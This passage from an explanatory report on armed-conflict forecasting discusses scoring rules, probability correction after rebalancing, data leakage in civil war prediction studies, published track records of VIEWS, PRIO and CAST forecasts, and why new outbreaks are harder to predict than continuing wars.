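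Something similar happens with real data. Before the challenge, Hegre and colleagues scored several simple forecasts for 2018 to 2023. These are the averages for countries:

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| The latest known month repeats | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| The same global range for every country | 56.17 | 1.14 |
| The country's own past 12 months as the range | 49.36 | 0.65 |

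The global range comes from 20 years of death counts in all countries, so it gives Norway the same risk as Syria. On the CRPS it is hardly better than a forecast of zero, though in 2022 it had the best CRPS of the four. It is clearly better than zero on the log score. For grid squares, forecasting zero everywhere had an average CRPS of 0.45, the same to two decimals as a range based on the past year in each square and its neighbours. The log score was 0.11 for the zero forecast and 0.09 for the range.

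A few very violent months can dominate the CRPS. The forecast that repeated the death tolls of the latest known month did worst overall, mainly because it scored 679 in 2023, when a forecast of zero deaths scored 54. It had used the tolls of October 2022 for every month of 2023, and they turned out to be far too high. A lower CRPS from one year to the next does not mean that a system has improved, so comparisons are fair only for the same places and months. The forecast of zero, for example, scored 23 in 2019 and 121 in 2022 because more people died in 2022.

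Hegre and colleagues also use an interval score, which is the width of a forecast's 90 percent range plus a penalty of 20 for each death by which the outcome falls outside it. In the invented grid square, that range is zero to zero, so the careful forecast gets the same score as one that rules out violence.

None of these scores gives credit for a near miss in place or time. If a model predicts 30 deaths in one grid square and they occur in the next one, it is wrong in both squares, while a model that predicted no deaths in either square is wrong in only one. An aid agency with a warehouse nearby might still find the first forecast more useful.

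### Probabilities from rebalanced data

A model trained on rare events tends to predict peace everywhere, so researchers often rebalance the training data. They may drop most of the peaceful cases at random, add copies of the cases where violence broke out, or give those cases more weight.

Removing peaceful cases from the training data inflates the predicted probabilities. Suppose the data contain 20 outbreaks and 980 peaceful cases, and the researchers keep all the outbreaks but only 20 of the peaceful cases. Half of the training data are now outbreaks, so the model gives an average country about a 50 percent probability of an outbreak, when the real figure is 2 percent.

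Gary King and Langche Zeng set out the standard correction in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

corrected odds = model's odds × [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]

Here b is the real base rate and s is the share of outbreaks in the rebalanced data. In the example, b is 0.02 and s is 0.5, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.02. A forecast of 50 percent becomes 2 percent, 80 percent becomes 7.5 percent and 90 percent becomes 15.5 percent. In logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability, researchers can make the same correction by changing one constant. King and Zeng also showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the risk of rare events when the data contain few of them, and proposed a separate correction.

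The correction does not change the order of the forecasts, so the AUC is the same before and after. A study that reports only AUC could therefore publish a risk of 80 percent when the correct figure is 7.5 percent, and readers could not detect the error from its score. They could detect it if the study also reported the Brier or log score.

The formula assumes that researchers dropped cases at random within each group and that the base rate will stay the same. Another approach is to adjust the probabilities using data from a later period that have not been rebalanced. Hegre et al. (2020) describe a similar approach in VIEWS, which used one separate period both to set the models' weights and to calibrate them against what happened.

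### Scoring a forecast too early

Many forecasts give the probability that a conflict will break out by a certain date. If one breaks out early, the forecast can be scored immediately, but if none does, it cannot be scored until the date has passed. Outbreaks will therefore be overrepresented among forecasts scored before that date.

Suppose 100 countries each have a 12 percent chance of an outbreak in the coming year, and a forecaster correctly gives each one 12 percent. After three months, about three have had an outbreak. Only those forecasts are settled, and the event happened in all of them, so scoring them alone makes the forecaster seem to have badly underestimated the risk. Counting the other 97 countries as peaceful would make the forecaster seem to have overestimated it, with an observed frequency of 3 percent against a forecast of 12.

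In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, collected in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That shift is small for a forecast of 50 percent, but it would be larger than a forecast of 1 percent.

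Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, including those already settled. A better solution is to publish a separate forecast for each period. VIEWS forecasts death tolls month by month, so its forecasts for the first three months can be scored after three months. The twelve-month probabilities on Conflictforecast.org cannot be scored until a full year has passed.

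Early scores can also change when the conflict data are revised. Hegre and colleagues planned to score the forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 against UCDP's provisional data, since the final data would not be ready in time.

### Data leakage in civil war studies

Even a suitable score is misleading if the test was unfair. Data leakage makes a test unfair by giving the model information, during training or testing, that it would not have when making a real forecast. Rebalancing can cause leakage if researchers copy the outbreaks before they separate the training data from the test data, because the same outbreak can then end up in both.

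Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked research on civil war prediction for leakage. From 124 papers published since 2016, they selected the 12 that had predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared all code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019).

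Muchlinski and colleagues' test data lacked more than 95 percent of its values, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps with software that processed the training and test data together and used the outcomes, war or peace, as an input. The filled-in values therefore contained clues about the outcomes the model was supposed to predict. For example, agricultural exports as a share of the economy were often similar in war and peace in the original records, but the filled-in values for war and peace did not overlap at all.

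This error helped random forests more than logistic regression. A decision tree can learn that peaceful cases lie within a narrow band of values, whereas a standard logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as a value increases. Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused the filled-in training data. Wang's paper critiqued Muchlinski and colleagues but did not identify the error.

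Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps again without the leakage and recalculated the AUCs:

| Study | Best machine-learning model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The fourth study, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different problem in that some of its predictors partly measured the war itself. It also predicted whether a civil war was under way, not whether one would start, although its abstract mentioned onset. Its best model was reported to be 99.0 percent accurate. After correction, the best model reached 97.5 percent, the same as assuming that each country's civil war status would not change from the previous year. The original study had compared its models with a forecast of peace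 everywhere, which was right 86.1 percent of the time.

In 2019, Muchlinski and colleagues had published a reply to two earlier critiques, with revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan used the revised code and found the same error in it. They thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for responding to drafts of their study, but do not say whether any of them accepted the corrections.

The recheck is strong evidence that these four papers did not show what they claimed, but weaker evidence about how well civil war can be predicted. The corrected figures for Muchlinski and colleagues still come from a test set made up almost entirely of guesses for missing data, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse using it. The other two studies in the table were missing less than a fifth of their data, so their corrected AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.82 are a better guide. All three studies used older kinds of country-level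 data, so the results do not rule out gains from monthly news or detailed event records.

### A dispute over eleven onsets

A second dispute was over whether theories of conflict improve forecasts. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) built a model from theories of how confrontations between governments and their opponents escalate. They reported that it predicted the onset of civil war better than models based on broader categories of events or slow-changing features of a country.

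Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, rechecked Blair and Sambanis's forecasts of civil war onset. The original paper had reported AUCs of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months, with some versions reaching 0.92. Beger and colleagues found that two of the competing models contained errors, and that the forecasts for the first half of 2016 had been scored on whether there was a civil war, not on whether one began. They also objected to Blair and Sambanis's use of smoothed ROC curves. An ordinary ROC curve rises in steps, one for each onset if there are no ties, and a smoothed curve can enclose a different area. After they fixed the errors and used ordinary curves, several competing models did better than the theory-based one.

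Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called this conclusion false. They described the criticisms as misguided or inconsequential and said the result depended entirely on what they considered a subjective choice between smoothed and ordinary curves. In further tests with other scores, they found their model did as well as the alternatives or better.

The test data contained only 11 onsets, too few to settle the question. On an ordinary ROC curve, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.09. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around the six-month AUC of 0.85. They also compared the theory-based model with four of its competitors, using the smoothed curves that Blair and Sambanis preferred, and its lead was not statistically significant in any of the comparisons.

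## How published forecasts compared with later events

The fairest test of a forecasting system is a prospective forecast, which is published before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers who test a model on past years already know which wars broke out, and that knowledge can influence their choice of predictors and settings even if no data leak into the training set. For example, ShapeFinder did better than VIEWS on grid squares in 2022 and 2023, according to *The geometry of conflict*, but its developer adapted it to grid squares after those years had ended. Prospective forecasts avoid this problem, but few long records of them exist.

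### The 2011 forecasts after nine years

One of the longest forecasting records began in 2011, when researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a probability of internal armed conflict for every country and every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the model, which classifies each country each year as having no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict. The researchers used data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely a country was to move between these categories, given its population, infant mortality, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions and recent conflicts at home and next door. They then simulated the future year by year, so that a simulated war in 2015 would affect the risk in 2016 for that country and its neighbours.

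Before relying on the model, the forecasters estimated it on data up to 2000 and tested it on 2007–2009, obtaining an AUC of 0.937. A decade after publication, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts for 2010–2018 with what had happened. Two of the three researchers had helped make the original forecasts.

| | Threshold for a warning | Recall | False positive rate |
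|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 2007–2009 | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

At the same threshold, the model missed more conflicts in its published forecasts than in the test, but it also raised fewer false alarms. These figures alone don't show whether the model had become better or worse at ranking countries. The test was also harder in one respect, because it used forecasts for seven to nine years ahead, while the published forecasts included years soon after the data ended.

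The figures also allow a rough check on calibration. About 15 percent of countries had an internal conflict in 2009. If the same share applied in 2010–2018, then 1,000 country-years would divide up as follows:

| Forecast probability | Conflict | No conflict | Share with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 30% to 50% | 60 | 25 | 71% |
| Below 30% | 45 | 820 | 5% |

In the middle group, the forecasts gave a 30 to 50 percent probability of conflict, but conflict occurred about 70 percent of the time, so these probabilities were too low. The 70 percent figure relies on rounded inputs and an assumption that 15 percent of country-years had conflict, but the true share would have to be below 7 percent to bring the figure down to 50 percent.

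The model's probabilities were too low, which is consistent with its larger error of predicting a decline in conflict. It predicted that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from 15 percent in 2009 to 7 percent in 2050, with an especially strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa. It did not predict the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011, and it had no predictors for political upheavals such as the Arab Spring. By 2025, nearly one in five countries had a state-based conflict. That figure includes wars between states, which the model did not cover, but it does not show the predicted decline.

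The model correctly predicted that Sri Lanka's conflict would end and that Burkina Faso would have one in 2015. It also identified most of the minor conflicts that would grow to more than 1,000 deaths a year, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) found that it did better on major conflicts than on minor ones.

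These rates measure incidence, so correctly predicting a country's tenth year of war counts as a success just as correctly predicting a new war does, even though the tenth year is much easier to predict. Nygård and colleagues' conclusion that it is possible to predict civil war is therefore too broad for these rates to support.

We can rarely tell from a single country whether forecast probabilities were right. The model gave the United States about a 10 percent risk of civil war in each year, which was high for a Western country. No civil war followed, but even if the risk was 10 percent a year and independent from year to year, there was a 39 percent chance of nine years without one.

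### Forecasting changes in violence

The VIEWS team held a competition in 2020 to find out whether models could predict more than the continuation of existing conflicts. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the rules. Fifteen teams forecast how deaths from state-based conflict in Africa would change, for countries, grid squares or both. They used data up to August 2020 and submitted their forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 by the end of September. The teams also made test forecasts for 2017–2019.

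The organisers defined change on a logarithmic scale:

change = ln(deaths in the forecast month + 1) − ln(deaths in the latest known month + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 100 to 270 deaths counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. The 1 is added because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A rise from zero deaths to one counts as 0.69, which is a large change for a single death.

The organisers scored forecasts mainly by mean squared error. Other scores included one that penalised forecasts for getting the direction of change wrong and one, for grid squares, that gave partial credit to forecasts of violence that were slightly off in time or place. The organisers also measured how much each entry improved the average of all the entries, so a team could earn credit for noticing something the others had missed.

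Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models did worse on common scores than a forecast of no change. They say even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

The scoring also makes the no-change baseline hard to beat. Suppose 100 grid squares are all quiet. A model correctly finds that five of them are at risk, and ten people then die in one of the five. The model's score depends on how many deaths it predicted in each of the five squares:

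| Deaths predicted in each of the five squares | Mean squared error over all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | 0.046 |
| 2.3 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.230 |

Finding the one violent square with only four false alarms would be impressive for such a rare event, but the model beats the no-change baseline only if it predicts very few deaths. If it predicts the correct number of deaths for the violent square and the same number for the other four, its error is four times the baseline's.

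Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) give a more positive account in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*. They write that models could predict changes in deaths "better than a baseline model", but do not say which baseline they mean. The competition also had benchmark models built with random forests, which used more than 400 predictors for countries and 40 for grid squares, so both accounts could be correct if they refer to different baselines. Or the better entries may have beaten the no-change baseline while most did not.

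Vesco and colleagues also report that a combination of all the models was significantly better than the average entry. Some advantage is guaranteed if the combination is a simple average and the score is mean squared error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, if the true change is 1 and two models predict 0 and 2, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has no error. The combination would be more useful if it beat the best single model or the no-change baseline.

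Among the individual entries, complex models with hundreds of parameters generally performed best. Models that used little more than the timing and location of past violence also did particularly well.

### The 2023/24 challenge

The next VIEWS competition, the 2023/24 challenge described earlier, used plain death counts instead of logarithmic changes, partly because the organisers had come to think that adding 1 to each count before taking its logarithm was arbitrary. The 13 teams submitted 24 models, with live forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 and test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023.

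The organisers appointed a four-member scoring committee, including an official from the German foreign ministry and a former member of the UN's humanitarian office. They planned to give about equal weight to the test years and the live year, so about half of the quantitative assessment would be based on years whose outcomes the contestants already knew.

PRIO reported that Conflictology, one of the organisers' own benchmarks, led for both countries and grid squares in February 2025, the eighth month of the live period. Conflictology uses no predictors and needs no training. For a country, it takes the death tolls of the past 12 months and treats each as equally likely to occur in any future month. If a country had ten months without deaths, one with 5 deaths and one with 40, Conflictology gives it a ten-in-twelve chance of no deaths next month and a one-in-twelve chance of 40.

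Conflictology cannot predict a new war, because it gives a 100% probability of no deaths to any country that has had none for a year. Its lead suggests that in those months the more complex models did not predict changes well enough to make up for their other errors. It also shows that a forecast can top this kind of ranking without helping anyone foresee an outbreak.

The closest competitors for countries were also fairly simple. One was David Randahl and Johan Vegelius's Observed Markov Model. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes how it assigns a country to a conflict state based on recorded deaths, then forecasts how the country might move between states. The other was Patrick Brandt's statistical model of death counts. For grid squares, the closest competitors were the tree-based models by Mittermaier and colleagues.

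Mittermaier and colleagues, citing the VIEWS team's evaluation, report that those tree-based models ended the live year ranked first among all the contestants' grid-square entries. They do not say whether the models also overtook Conflictology, which was not a contestant's entry. They give detailed scores for the test years. The table shows the CRPS (lower is better) for their main model, for a forecast of zero everywhere and for the best of the organisers' simple benchmarks in each year.

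| Year | Tree-based model | Zero everywhere | Best simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.223 |

The tree-based model was best in all six years, but its lead over the best benchmark ranged from about 10 percent in 2018 to less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022. In those two years, a few extremely deadly months that no model predicted made up most of every model's score.

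To find out whether such small differences matter, Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation. They created near-perfect forecasts, then swapped the forecasts for some violent squares with the zero forecasts for peaceful ones. Each additional 10 percent of violent squares swapped raised the CRPS by 0.018 in the 2018 simulation and by 0.027 in the 2023 one. Their best models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, equivalent to placing roughly 3 or 4 percent more of the violent squares correctly. The researchers consider this a real improvement. The model also led in every year, which is better evidence than the simulation that its lead was not luck.

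They also ranked their main model against five benchmarks in each country. Across all countries, the model's average rank on the CRPS was only fifth out of six. About half of the countries had no deaths in a given year, and in those countries the model scored worse than forecasts of zero because it always leaves a small chance of violence. Among only the countries with deaths, it came first on all three of the challenge's scores.

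Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the countries with deaths matter most. That is reasonable from an aid agency's point of view, but choosing cases by their outcome leaves out false alarms. This favours any model that predicts more violence, even one that exaggerates the risk everywhere.

### The deadliest countries

Each year, VIEWS also forecasts which countries will have the most deaths from state-based conflict. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. PRIO calls this a strong record but does not compare it with a simple list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries, which could also do well because wars tend to continue.

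A top-ten list is also a poor test of how well a system predicts the number of deaths. A system would get full credit for including Ukraine whether it predicted 5,000 or 50,000 deaths there. Near the bottom of the list, small errors can decide whether a country is included. In the forecasts for 2026, Yemen is ninth with 1,300 predicted deaths and Burkina Faso is tenth with 1,200.

The forecasts for 2026 can be scored in full only after the year ends, but they can already be compared with the deaths that UCDP had provisionally recorded when PRIO published them:

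| | Recorded, January–October 2025 | Same rate over 12 months | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 71,500 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 16,800 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 8,600 | 4,300 |

All three forecasts are half the 2025 rate or less. PRIO says that the forecast for Palestine and Israel partly reflects the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, and that the model allows for both this war and the one in Ukraine ending in 2026. It also says that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative. If "conservative" means that the forecasts are usually too low, users would need to adjust them upward when planning for the number of victims.

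An average of several possible outcomes may not be close to any of them. For example, suppose there was a 40 percent chance that the war in Ukraine would continue all year at its 2025 rate and a 60 percent chance that it would stop on 1 January. The expected death toll would be about 28,600, close to the VIEWS forecast, but the actual toll would be either about 71,500 or zero, and a planner would need to prepare for both.

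The provisional counts may also have been too low. Uppsala University's later figures for the whole of 2025 imply about 95,000 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine, compared with 71,500 in the table. Some of the difference may come from heavier fighting at the end of the year or from deaths in Russia, but late reports and revisions could account for some of it.

These numbers are easy to misread, as the forecast for Sudan shows. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it a "clear warning bell" because it had more than doubled in a month. But even the higher forecast was well below the number of deaths already recorded in 2025, so someone who compared only the two annual figures would conclude that VIEWS expected the war to become less deadly.

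### CAST's monthly reports

ACLED has published a monthly comparison of CAST's forecasts with the events it later recorded. For April 2025, ACLED (2025) reports that CAST predicted 14,267 violent events worldwide, 542 fewer than took place, an error of about 4 percent. Errors for different types of event partly offset each other in this total. There were 891 more explosions and other remote attacks than predicted, so the other two types together must have been 349 below their forecasts.

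Errors in different countries can cancel out in the same way. Only six of the countries and territories with at least 20 violent events in April were within 5 percent of their forecasts. The reports for four months give the following results:

| Month | Active countries within 5% | Largest misses, forecast too low | Largest misses, forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | DR Congo, Brazil, Sudan, Iraq | Myanmar |
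| February 2024 | 9 | Lebanon, Palestine | Iraq, Sudan, Syria |
| March 2025 | 4 | Ethiopia, Iraq, Palestine, Ukraine | Russia |
| April 2025 | 6 | Yemen, Palestine, Ukraine | Sudan, Syria |

The forecast was too low in 13 of these 20 large misses, but four months are too few to establish a general bias. The forecasts for Iraq and Sudan were too low in January 2024 and too high in February. This pattern would occur if violence rose suddenly, pushed up the next forecast, and then subsided.

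The counts of countries within 5 percent are hard to interpret without knowing how many countries had at least 20 events. The 5 percent limit is also very strict for a country with only 20 events, since a forecast that is wrong by two falls outside it. A comparison with a simple forecast, such as the previous month's total, would show more clearly whether CAST was any more accurate. The global total may not be very hard to predict, since CAST's forecasts for April, May and June 2025 differed from one another by less than 6 percent.

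Some events enter ACLED's data late, which also complicates its early accuracy checks. If ACLED later added 300 events to its April total, CAST's error would grow from 542 events to 842. In a month when CAST had predicted too many events, late additions would reduce its error. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) warns that forecasts themselves may be biased if they treat the latest counts as complete.

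None of these figures tests CAST's high and low estimates, which ACLED bases on past errors. To check whether a 95 percent range is well calibrated, ACLED would have to count how often the number of later events fell within it.

Even then, a single average could mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 provinces are quiet and always stay within their forecast ranges, while the other ten are violent and do so only half the time. Overall coverage would be 95 percent, but the ranges would be unreliable in the places where people most need them. A useful test would therefore report coverage separately for quiet and violent provinces.

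### Where, when and how many

The published records most strongly support the claim that models can identify which countries are at greater risk. Nygård and colleagues found that the 2011 model was good at separating countries that had a civil war at some point from those that never did. They also found that it often predicted that a war would occur but not when.

A high AUC does not show that a model can predict timing. Suppose a forecaster covers ten countries for ten years. Two are in conflict for five years each, and the other eight are always at peace. The forecaster gives the first two a 50 percent risk every year and the others 1 percent. The AUC is 0.94, about the same as in the 2013 study's test, even though the forecasts never change from year to year. The probabilities are also well calibrated. To measure skill at timing, researchers would have to compare violent and peaceful years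 within the same country. For the two countries at risk, that comparison would give an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

The same weakness appears in smaller areas and over shorter periods. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model was better at predicting where people would die than when, and that the rises and falls in its forecasts rarely matched those in the recorded deaths. Its forecasts were also imprecise about location. Near active conflicts, it gave similar forecasts for whole groups of neighbouring squares, but violence then occurred in only some of them.

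Predicting the number of deaths is harder still. In all but the most violent squares, the most likely death toll in Mittermaier and colleagues' forecasts was zero, so a higher risk appeared as a greater chance of at least one death. The forecasts allowed for sudden peaks in violence, but as unlikely events that could happen in any month. A user could therefore identify dangerous areas but would have little basis for expecting an attack in one month rather than another.

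## Why new outbreaks are harder to predict than continuing wars

A country that has just stopped fighting is likely to start again soon, while one that has been at peace for ten years very rarely sees an outbreak. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured it using UCDP's records of deaths. Just after violence stops, the risk that it will resume in the next month is close to 40 percent. Among countries with more than two years of peace, the monthly risk averages about 0.5 percent, and after ten years it is about 0.2 percent.

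Almost 90 percent of the onsets in Mueller and Rauh's study came within two years of earlier violence, partly because they counted an onset whenever somebody died after at least one month without deaths. A country with deaths in March and May but none in April therefore had an onset in May. Many such onsets are the same war resuming after a short pause.

A very simple rule would do well on this definition: give a warning whenever anyone has died in political violence in the past two years. The data contain 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, leaving out months of continuing violence. With Mueller and Rauh's rounded rates, the rule's results would look roughly like this:

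| | Onset next month | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in the past two years | 1,900 | 11,900 | 13,800 |
| No violence in the past two years | 210 | 42,000 | 42,200 |

The rule would have a recall of 90 percent, a false positive rate of 22 percent and an AUC of about 0.84, without using any information about politics, the economy or current events. But it would miss all 210 onsets that followed a longer peace, which are the ones a government is least likely to expect.

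### Forecasts for countries long at peace

Mueller and Rauh call predicting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem". To study it, they scored their forecasts separately for countries that had gone ten years without a conflict death. They made a forecast for every month from February 2005 to August 2020, each time training a random forest only on earlier data.

One version of the model used only the history of violence, in the form of three numbers: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths and since the last month with at least 500. Another used only the news, which the researchers had reduced to 30 topics, and the amount of coverage. A combined version used both. These are the AUCs for forecasts one month ahead:

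| Predictors | All onsets | Onsets after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| History of violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For countries long at peace, the history of violence predicted onsets no better than chance, and all of the combined model's skill came from the news. News became the better predictor once about 30 months had passed since the last violence. This benefit is not visible in the scores for all onsets, where news appears to add nothing to the history of violence.

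Before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, terrorism took up almost twice its usual share of the news. Religion also received more coverage, while the economy, trade and transport received less. The decision trees tended to sort countries by past violence first and by news coverage later, so news mattered most among countries with similar histories of violence. Mueller and Rauh also tried adding political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and the prices of 60 commodities, but none of these consistently improved the combined model.

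The gap widened when the combined model forecast further ahead. For onsets within the next year, its AUC rose to 0.96 for all cases but fell to 0.71 for countries with ten years of peace. A system can therefore seem more accurate at longer horizons even though its forecasts of new violence get worse.

Precision also falls sharply for countries long at peace. Mueller and colleagues tested the later Conflictforecast.org model on data from 2010 onwards. For the onset of armed conflict within twelve months, its precision was above 80 percent at a recall of just over 50 percent. When they counted only onsets after five years of peace, precision was about 20 percent at a recall of 20 percent. For every ten such outbreaks, the model would flag two, miss eight and raise eight false alarms. A precision of 20 percent is still several times better than chance, because only a few percent of these countries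 see an outbreak within a year.

The 2021 model did not predict the violence that UCDP recorded in Belarus in August 2020. Its estimate of the risk there rose sharply only afterwards, when Belarus had a recent history of conflict. In Lesotho, the model detected a deep political crisis in 2014, which included gunfire during what observers described as a coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no onset. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the model estimated a high risk long before violence broke out but did not predict when it would start.

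Some outbreaks came with almost no warning signs in the model's data. The 10,000 country-months with the lowest forecasts still included nine onsets, and Mueller and Rauh found no clear features common to all nine.

### Rich local data from Colombia and Indonesia

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more detailed data improves forecasts in Colombia and Indonesia, chosen because few developing countries have better local records. It forecast violence one year ahead in Colombian municipalities and in Indonesian subdistricts, which have a median population of about 22,000. The Indonesian data combined records of violence from the archives of 120 local newspapers with more than 400 other variables.

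The models for Colombia and Indonesia were good at finding hot spots, meaning places with at least five violent incidents in a year. About 10 percent of Indonesian subdistricts met that threshold each year. The best predictors were detailed histories of violence, including who took part and how many people died. Models without those histories did almost as well by using local characteristics, such as rugged terrain in Colombia or religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia. These characteristics barely change from year to year, so they are little help in predicting when violence will occur.

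The models did poorly at predicting new outbreaks, escalations or departures from a place's usual level of violence. In Indonesia, an escalation meant a rise of about 4.7 incidents from one year to the next, which happened in 3.3 percent of cases. Data on elections, natural disasters, the weather and commodity prices hardly helped, even though other studies have found that such events contribute to violence. Blattman and colleagues conclude that even these unusually good data are not yet enough for a workable early-warning system.

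One result suggests that economic and political shocks do matter. When the researchers trained a model on some places and used it to predict violence in others, information about these shocks usually improved the predictions. They explain that models trained on earlier years to predict later ones had too few examples of the shocks that came later. If the price of coffee collapses for the first time in 2003, a model trained on 1998 to 2002 has no basis for estimating the effect, but a model trained on half of the country's districts in all years does.

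A real forecaster could not use this second method, because it requires knowing what happened elsewhere in the same year. But it suggests that forecasts should improve as records grow longer. Blattman and colleagues expect this improvement to be slow, because each year adds only one more year of data.

### Whether war is partly unpredictable

Some of the information that determines whether a war breaks out may be unavailable to anyone beforehand. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that this is true of wars between states. If forecasters instead lack only the right data or methods, their forecasts of new outbreaks should gradually improve.

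Gartzke builds on a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War is destructive, so if two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would be better off agreeing to that result without fighting. Both sides can see a difference in military strength, and the weaker side can make concessions, so that difference does not explain why they fight. But neither can see how much the other is willing to suffer, and each has a reason to bluff about it. A researcher would therefore have to know more than the governments themselves to predict which disputes will end in war.

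A numerical example shows how this works. It follows the version in Coletta and Gartzke (2003), *Testing War in the Error Term*, which corrected an error in the original paper. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. A war would cost A 20. A does not know what it would cost B, but considers every figure from 0 to 40 equally likely.

If A demands 60, B is left with 40. B's expected gain from a war is 50 minus its costs, so B will fight if its costs are below 10, and there is a 25 percent chance of that. These are the results of three possible demands:

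| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50.0 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0 |

Demanding 60 is A's best choice, although it carries a real risk of war. An outside observer would see the same demand and the same two armies whether or not war followed, because the outcome depends on a cost only B knows.

Gartzke's original calculation put the chance of war at 50 percent. Gartzke argued that researchers might become good at predicting crises, but would probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones would become wars. In the corrected version, the chance of war depends on both sides' costs. If war cost A 30 instead of 20, A would demand only 55, and the chance of war would fall to 12.5 percent.

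Coletta and Gartzke point out that the correction makes the theory harder to test, because researchers cannot measure these costs well. But the correction leaves more room for forecasting than the original paper did. Even a rough indication of each side's costs could help a forecaster tell the more dangerous crises from the safer ones.

The argument also applies less directly to civil wars, the main subject of most conflict forecasts. Gartzke notes that civil wars seem to result more often from a different problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement. Outsiders may be able to see some signs of this mistrust, such as a failing ceasefire.

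Gartzke's argument could account for many false alarms like the one in Lesotho, but it is a weaker explanation for missed outbreaks, because hidden information does not explain why a model would fail to detect a crisis at all. If every crisis had a 25 percent chance of becoming a war, a system that identified every crisis would have a precision of 25 percent and a recall of 100 percent. For countries with five years of peace, Conflictforecast.org had a precision of about 20 percent, but its recall was also only 20 percent.

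### Too few cases and changing causes

Forecasters also have few new outbreaks to learn from. Mueller and Rauh's test covered about 190 countries for 187 months. Even if every country had already been at peace for ten years, a monthly risk of 0.2 percent would have produced only about 70 onsets, and the real number must have been lower. For countries that had been at peace that long, the 95 percent confidence interval for the combined model's AUC ran from 0.71 to 0.86. A test of this size could easily fail to detect a useful improvement, such as a rise in AUC from 0.79 to 0.83.

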